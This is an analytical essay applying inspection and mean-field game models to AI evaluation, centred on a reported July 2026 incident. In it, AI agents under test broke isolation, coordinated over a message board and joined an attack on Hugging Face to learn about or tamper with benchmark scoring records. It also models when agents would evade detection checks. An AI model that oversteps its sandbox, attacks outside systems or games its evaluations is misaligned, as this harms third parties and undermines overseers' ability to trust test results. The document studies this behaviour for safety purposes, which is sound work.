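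The second example also depends on weak defenders staying weak. Suppose instead that each defender can become strong by giving up 0.5 in payoff, with the other payoffs unchanged. If defenders can't prove their strength, only a quarter of them become strong, the attacker launches a major attack 5% of the time and a minor one otherwise, and each defender gets 1.4 on average. If they can prove it, they all become strong and prove it, the attacker leaves them alone, and each gets 2.5. Disclosure now helps the defenders because it rewards them for improving their security.

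Publication can also be selective. Mattsson and colleagues describe a game with four equally likely states. Knowing the state helps only the defender in two of them and only the attacker in the other two. Always publishing the state gives the defender an average payoff of 0.5, the same as never publishing it. Publishing it only when it helps the defender raises that payoff to 0.75.

Narrow redaction rights are meant to achieve the same kind of separation. An evaluator could report that a developer's monitoring misses a class of attacks, but withhold the instructions for carrying one out until the developer has fixed the problem. Real findings are rarely so easy to separate, because a description detailed enough for other developers to check their own systems may also be detailed enough for an attacker to use. Even when all the payoffs are known, the best policy can be very hard to find. Mattsson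 and colleagues cite a proof that computing the highest payoff a defender can get from public signals is NP-hard even in a restricted class of security games, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time.

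## AI agents as the audited party in the July 2026 Hugging Face incident

A modeller who puts an AI system under test in the developer's place has to give it payoffs, beliefs and a penalty, even though the system, unlike a company under audit, has no money, customers or licence to lose. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face left an unusually complete record to check such a model against.

### What the agents did

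OpenAI was testing AI agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the Hugging Face attack. METR concludes that they were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked, not to steal answers. They already had a shortcut to the answers, but they had read the benchmark's paper and expected the scorer to reject any answer obtained that way. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check for this. OpenAI concluded in its August report, quoted in Graber's *Mean Field Games as a Tool for AI Safety* (2026), that the agents "did all of this for no improvement on evaluation score".

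Many of the agents were certain to fail if they followed the rules. The benchmark's developers estimate that 30–40% of its targets are impossible to exploit in the intended way. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed came from a set of 198 that no model had ever solved.

The evidence about motives is weaker than the head counts because METR delegated much of its analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack, and warns that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing. Of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, 97 were seeking information about the scorer or access to it, 89 were seeking a solution or records of other attempts, 25 were acting on a direct assignment from another agent, and 21 were helping their peers.

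### A game with very many players

In a mean-field game, each of very many players responds to the average behaviour of the others, and no single player noticeably affects that average. The modeller can then solve one typical player's problem instead of hundreds of linked ones. In equilibrium, the players' best responses to the average produce that same average.

The players in Graber's model are agents that have already seen a shortcut answer. Each gets 1 for passing and 0 for failing, and believes with probability π that the scorer checks where an answer came from. An agent that submits the answer therefore expects to pass with probability 1 − π. It can instead join the attack to try to alter the record that the scorer would read. While attacking, it expects to succeed at a rate of ψ per hour and to be detected, which results in a score of 0, at a rate of η per hour. Graber calls η the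 perceived detection hazard.

An agent that attacks until one of these things happens succeeds with probability ψ/(ψ + η). Attacking is therefore better than submitting the answer if ψ/(ψ + η) is greater than 1 − π, or

π > η / (ψ + η).

If ψ is 1 and η is 0.5, an attacker succeeds two-thirds of the time, so an agent attacks if it thinks the probability of a check, π, is above one-third. A time limit doesn't change this threshold, because an attacker that runs out of time can still submit the answer and pass with probability 1 − π.

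The full model also lets agents help one another. Attackers may find a general method that fixes everyone's record, at a rate *a* times the share of agents attacking, and each agent gives a weight ε to the benefit for the group. No attack is then the only equilibrium if

π ≤ η / (η + ψ + εaM),

where M is the largest number of agents on the message board at once, as a share of all that ever used it. In the incident, M was 47%. With *a* = 1 and ε = 0.99, no agent attacks at a belief of 25% or less. Above 33% they all attack eventually, and in between some may.

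In the inspection game, a higher chance of an audit deterred violations, but here an agent that expects a check has more reason to attack, because the attack targets the evidence the check relies on. The check still deters an agent that can solve its own task, since that agent is sure to pass honestly and would lose π by looking at the shortcut. This fits METR's observation that a small fraction of agents stayed focused on their own tasks.

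### Announcing, concealing or protecting the check

If π is 0, no agent attacks, whatever the other parameters are. The model therefore seems to support announcing that the scorer won't check for cheating. Graber doubts this policy, because an evaluation that openly can't detect cheating no longer serves its purpose. Announcing a strict check makes the evaluation credible but also makes its records worth attacking. In simulations with an artificial population and the numbers above, no agents attack at a belief of 20%, about two-thirds attack at 28%, and all attack by 40%.

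If the evaluator conceals the rule, each agent must estimate the chance of a check. The July agents relied on the benchmark's published paper, which described a check. With the numbers above, even an agent that put the chance at 50% would attack, so concealing the rule prevents attacks only if agents happen to think a check is unlikely.

OpenAI had the worst combination. Its agents expected a check and attacked, but no check protected the score. Graber argues that adding one would not have prevented the attack, because the agents acted on what they expected rather than on what the scorer did. A real check would also have given them something to gain from tampering.

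Graber prefers to secure the records so that neither a single attacker nor the whole group can alter them. Attacking then brings only risk, and no agent attacks unless it is certain that a check will happen. Graber concedes that this result is nearly true by definition, because in the model the only benefit of attacking is altering the records. Many of the real attackers were also looking for solutions, so secure records might not have stopped them all.

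The defender could also raise the perceived hazard, for example with decoy credentials that no legitimate task uses and that trigger an alert when used. Without the group benefit, raising η from 0.5 to 1 lifts the threshold from 33% to 50%, and raising it to 4 lifts the threshold to 80%. Since only the perceived hazard matters, decoys that agents don't know about would catch attackers without deterring them.

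### The assumptions against the record

The July agents were copies of two models, which made them more alike than any group of companies, but they did not have equal influence. METR estimates that a single agent sent about 10% of all work assignments during its active periods. Of 30 randomly chosen agents, 9 had received work that could be traced back to it. A few agents also made the discoveries that opened up the attack. Graber therefore uses the game model to describe the several hundred agents that responded to those discoveries. In versions where the attackers as a whole make the discoveries, the discoveries typically come 11 to 20 hours after the surge in attacks that they should have caused.

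The detection hazard in the model represents only the risk the agents expected. OpenAI's monitoring did not raise an alert until July 19, a week after activity on the board had wound down, and nobody has measured how much risk the agents thought they were taking. Assuming a constant hourly hazard also leads to a wrong prediction. In the basic model, agents that arrive late with many hours left to run stay out of the attack, because the risk of detection builds up over time. For the 556 agents in the main late wave, the predicted median time left was 11 hours for attackers and 45.5 hours for non-attackers. The actual medians were 18.6 hours for attackers and 3.1 hours for non-attackers.

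The attack did not raise the agents' scores, but the model can still explain it because it needs only an expected payoff. It is harder to say what the agents expected to gain. Most wanted information about the scorer, but learning that it was lenient would not have changed the score of an agent that was going to pass anyway. Graber treats the attack as a search for a working method and acknowledges that this overstates the value of information. Some agents also risked ruining their own task by running experiments to inform the group, whereas a selfish player would leave those risks to others. The weight ε can represent the agents' behaviour, but there is no evidence for how large it should be.

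The messages cast doubt on the assumption that agents chose independently. About 22% of the agents on the board were attacking for 32 hours, and then the share rose to 92% in roughly 13 hours. This looks like a bank run, in which each person joins because others have. In Graber's basic model, though, an additional attacker usually makes waiting more attractive, because someone else may then find the general method sooner.

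In one of the best-fitting versions, agents have different beliefs and no influence on each other. ψ starts at 0.0001 per hour and doubles with each of six publicly posted discoveries, while η stays at 0.001. The last column below is derived from that version's distribution of beliefs, whose median is 37%.

| Discoveries so far | An agent attacks if its belief in a check exceeds | Agents with such a belief |
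|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91% | 19% |
| 1 | 83% | 21% |
| 2 | 71% | 26% |
| 3 | 56% | 35% |
| 4 | 38% | 49% |
| 5 | 24% | 67% |
| 6 | 14% | 85% |

Few agents start attacking after the first two discoveries and many start after the last four, so the attackers grow from a steady minority to a majority without any agent copying another. In the record, only 57% of all the agents on the board ever attacked, partly because many runs ended before the later discoveries.

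This version's typical error in predicting the cumulative share of attackers is about 0.02, compared with 0.043 for a simple S-shaped curve with no theory behind it and 0.054 for the basic model, in which all agents share one belief. The better fit is modest evidence for the theory, because Graber took the times of the discoveries from the record and chose the distribution of beliefs to fit this one incident. It shows that public news and differing expectations could have produced the surge, though personal messages may still have mattered. Graber proposes comparing agents that received assignments with otherwise similar agents that did not, but the published data don't show who received them.

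### Training the players instead of predicting them

Agarwal and colleagues adapt the inspection game to design training. One AI model, the solver, answers a question or abstains, and a second, the auditor, decides whether to flag the answer for a closer check. Ordinary training may give the solver an extra reward, Ω, for a persuasive wrong answer. If a flagged answer turns out to be wrong, the solver's reward falls by D. In the mixed equilibrium, the auditor flags a share Ω/D of answers. As in the inspection game, the penalty affects how often the auditor flags answers but not how often the solver is wrong.

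They don't expect trained models to settle at this equilibrium. They use "incentive" to mean only that the training signal makes a behaviour slightly more likely. Training can keep the two models cycling, like the developer and auditor in the opening example, and perhaps no setting of their weights produces the equilibrium probabilities.

The method therefore changes the rewards during training:

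1. Train both models for a while with fixed rewards.
2. Stop the training and test how the two behave together.
3. Score the results by what the human overseer values.
4. Use the score to choose new rewards, and repeat.

In a small demonstration, the overseer receives 1 for a correct answer that the auditor leaves alone, 0.5 for a wrong answer that the auditor catches, 0.1 for an abstention, −0.3 for a false alarm and −1 for a missed wrong answer. The overseer would like the solver to be right and the auditor not to intervene. That outcome is not an equilibrium as long as wrong answers bring an extra reward, so fixed rewards would not keep the models there.

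Agarwal and colleagues then trained a pair of programming models based on Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model. Their method reduced hallucinations, meaning plausible but wrong answers, by up to 52% compared with the best alternatives they tried. On LiveCodeBench, another set of programming problems, the reduction was 32% compared with training on a fixed right-or-wrong reward. Solvers trained without an auditor came close to refusing every question, which also prevents hallucinations, but the new method avoided this.

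These results support judging trained models by what they do instead of by an equilibrium formula. They are relative reductions, so they don't show how many wrong answers remained. They also come from one small model in a field where running the code can reveal errors. The solver had no way to tamper with the auditor's evidence, which the July agents were trying to do.

### Whether a trained model is a rational player

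Some of the July agents wrote as though they were calculating the payoffs in Graber's model. According to METR, agents recruiting for a risky experiment told an agent that had already seen its shortcut answer that it faced "NO scoring value loss". A modeller can treat payoffs as a summary of such choices without claiming that an agent wants anything. Economists treat companies in much the same way, although managers may disagree and rarely solve games. Graber also argues that if a safeguard works for every value of the agents' parameters, the overseer doesn't need to know what the agents are like.

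The first argument against modelling an AI agent as the audited party is that a penalty in training changes the player. A company that pays a fine is still the same company and can take the next fine into account, whereas a training penalty changes the model's weights. The new model may avoid the penalised act without expecting any penalty, while failing an evaluation may have no effect on the model. The criminologists Lemieux and Abouzeid call the agents deviant but not criminal, because criminal vocabulary assumes intent, and they use deterrence theory only as an analogy. They also cite experiments in which penalising a model's visible reasoning made that reasoning less useful for monitoring.

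The July agents also differed from a company in how they updated their beliefs. They took a belief from a document about the benchmark, applied it to a scorer that worked differently, and never corrected it. A company can learn from repeated audits, though it has none to learn from before its first. Lemieux and Abouzeid use words such as "believed" only to describe what an agent wrote in its reasoning.

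The agents may also have joined the attack out of habit. METR reports that they recognised it as out of scope and unethical but had a general inclination to help their peers, and one researcher pointed out that training had taught them to collaborate in certain cases. Changing what the agents expected from the scorer should have changed how many attacked if they were responding to expected scores, but would have made little difference if habit was the main cause. The July record isn't enough to distinguish these explanations, because all the agents faced the same scorer and had access to the same paper. An evaluator could test them by giving agents the same tasks in a sealed environment and varying what they are told about scoring and monitoring.

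One remedy applies whether the agent responds to payoffs or acts from habit. Lemieux and Abouzeid recommend feasible goals and approved ways to stop, drawing on the sociologist Robert Merton's argument that people improvise when a goal matters a great deal and the legitimate route to it is blocked. In Graber's payoffs, an honest agent with an impossible task gets 0, but an evaluation could instead give credit for correctly reporting that the task was impossible. With ψ = 1 and η = 0.5, a credit above two-thirds would be worth more to the agent than even a long attack. Protecting the records would lower ψ and therefore the credit needed. For a model that acts from habit, rewarding such reports in training could build a better habit. However, the evaluator would have to know which tasks are impossible, or agents could claim the credit for tasks that are merely hard.
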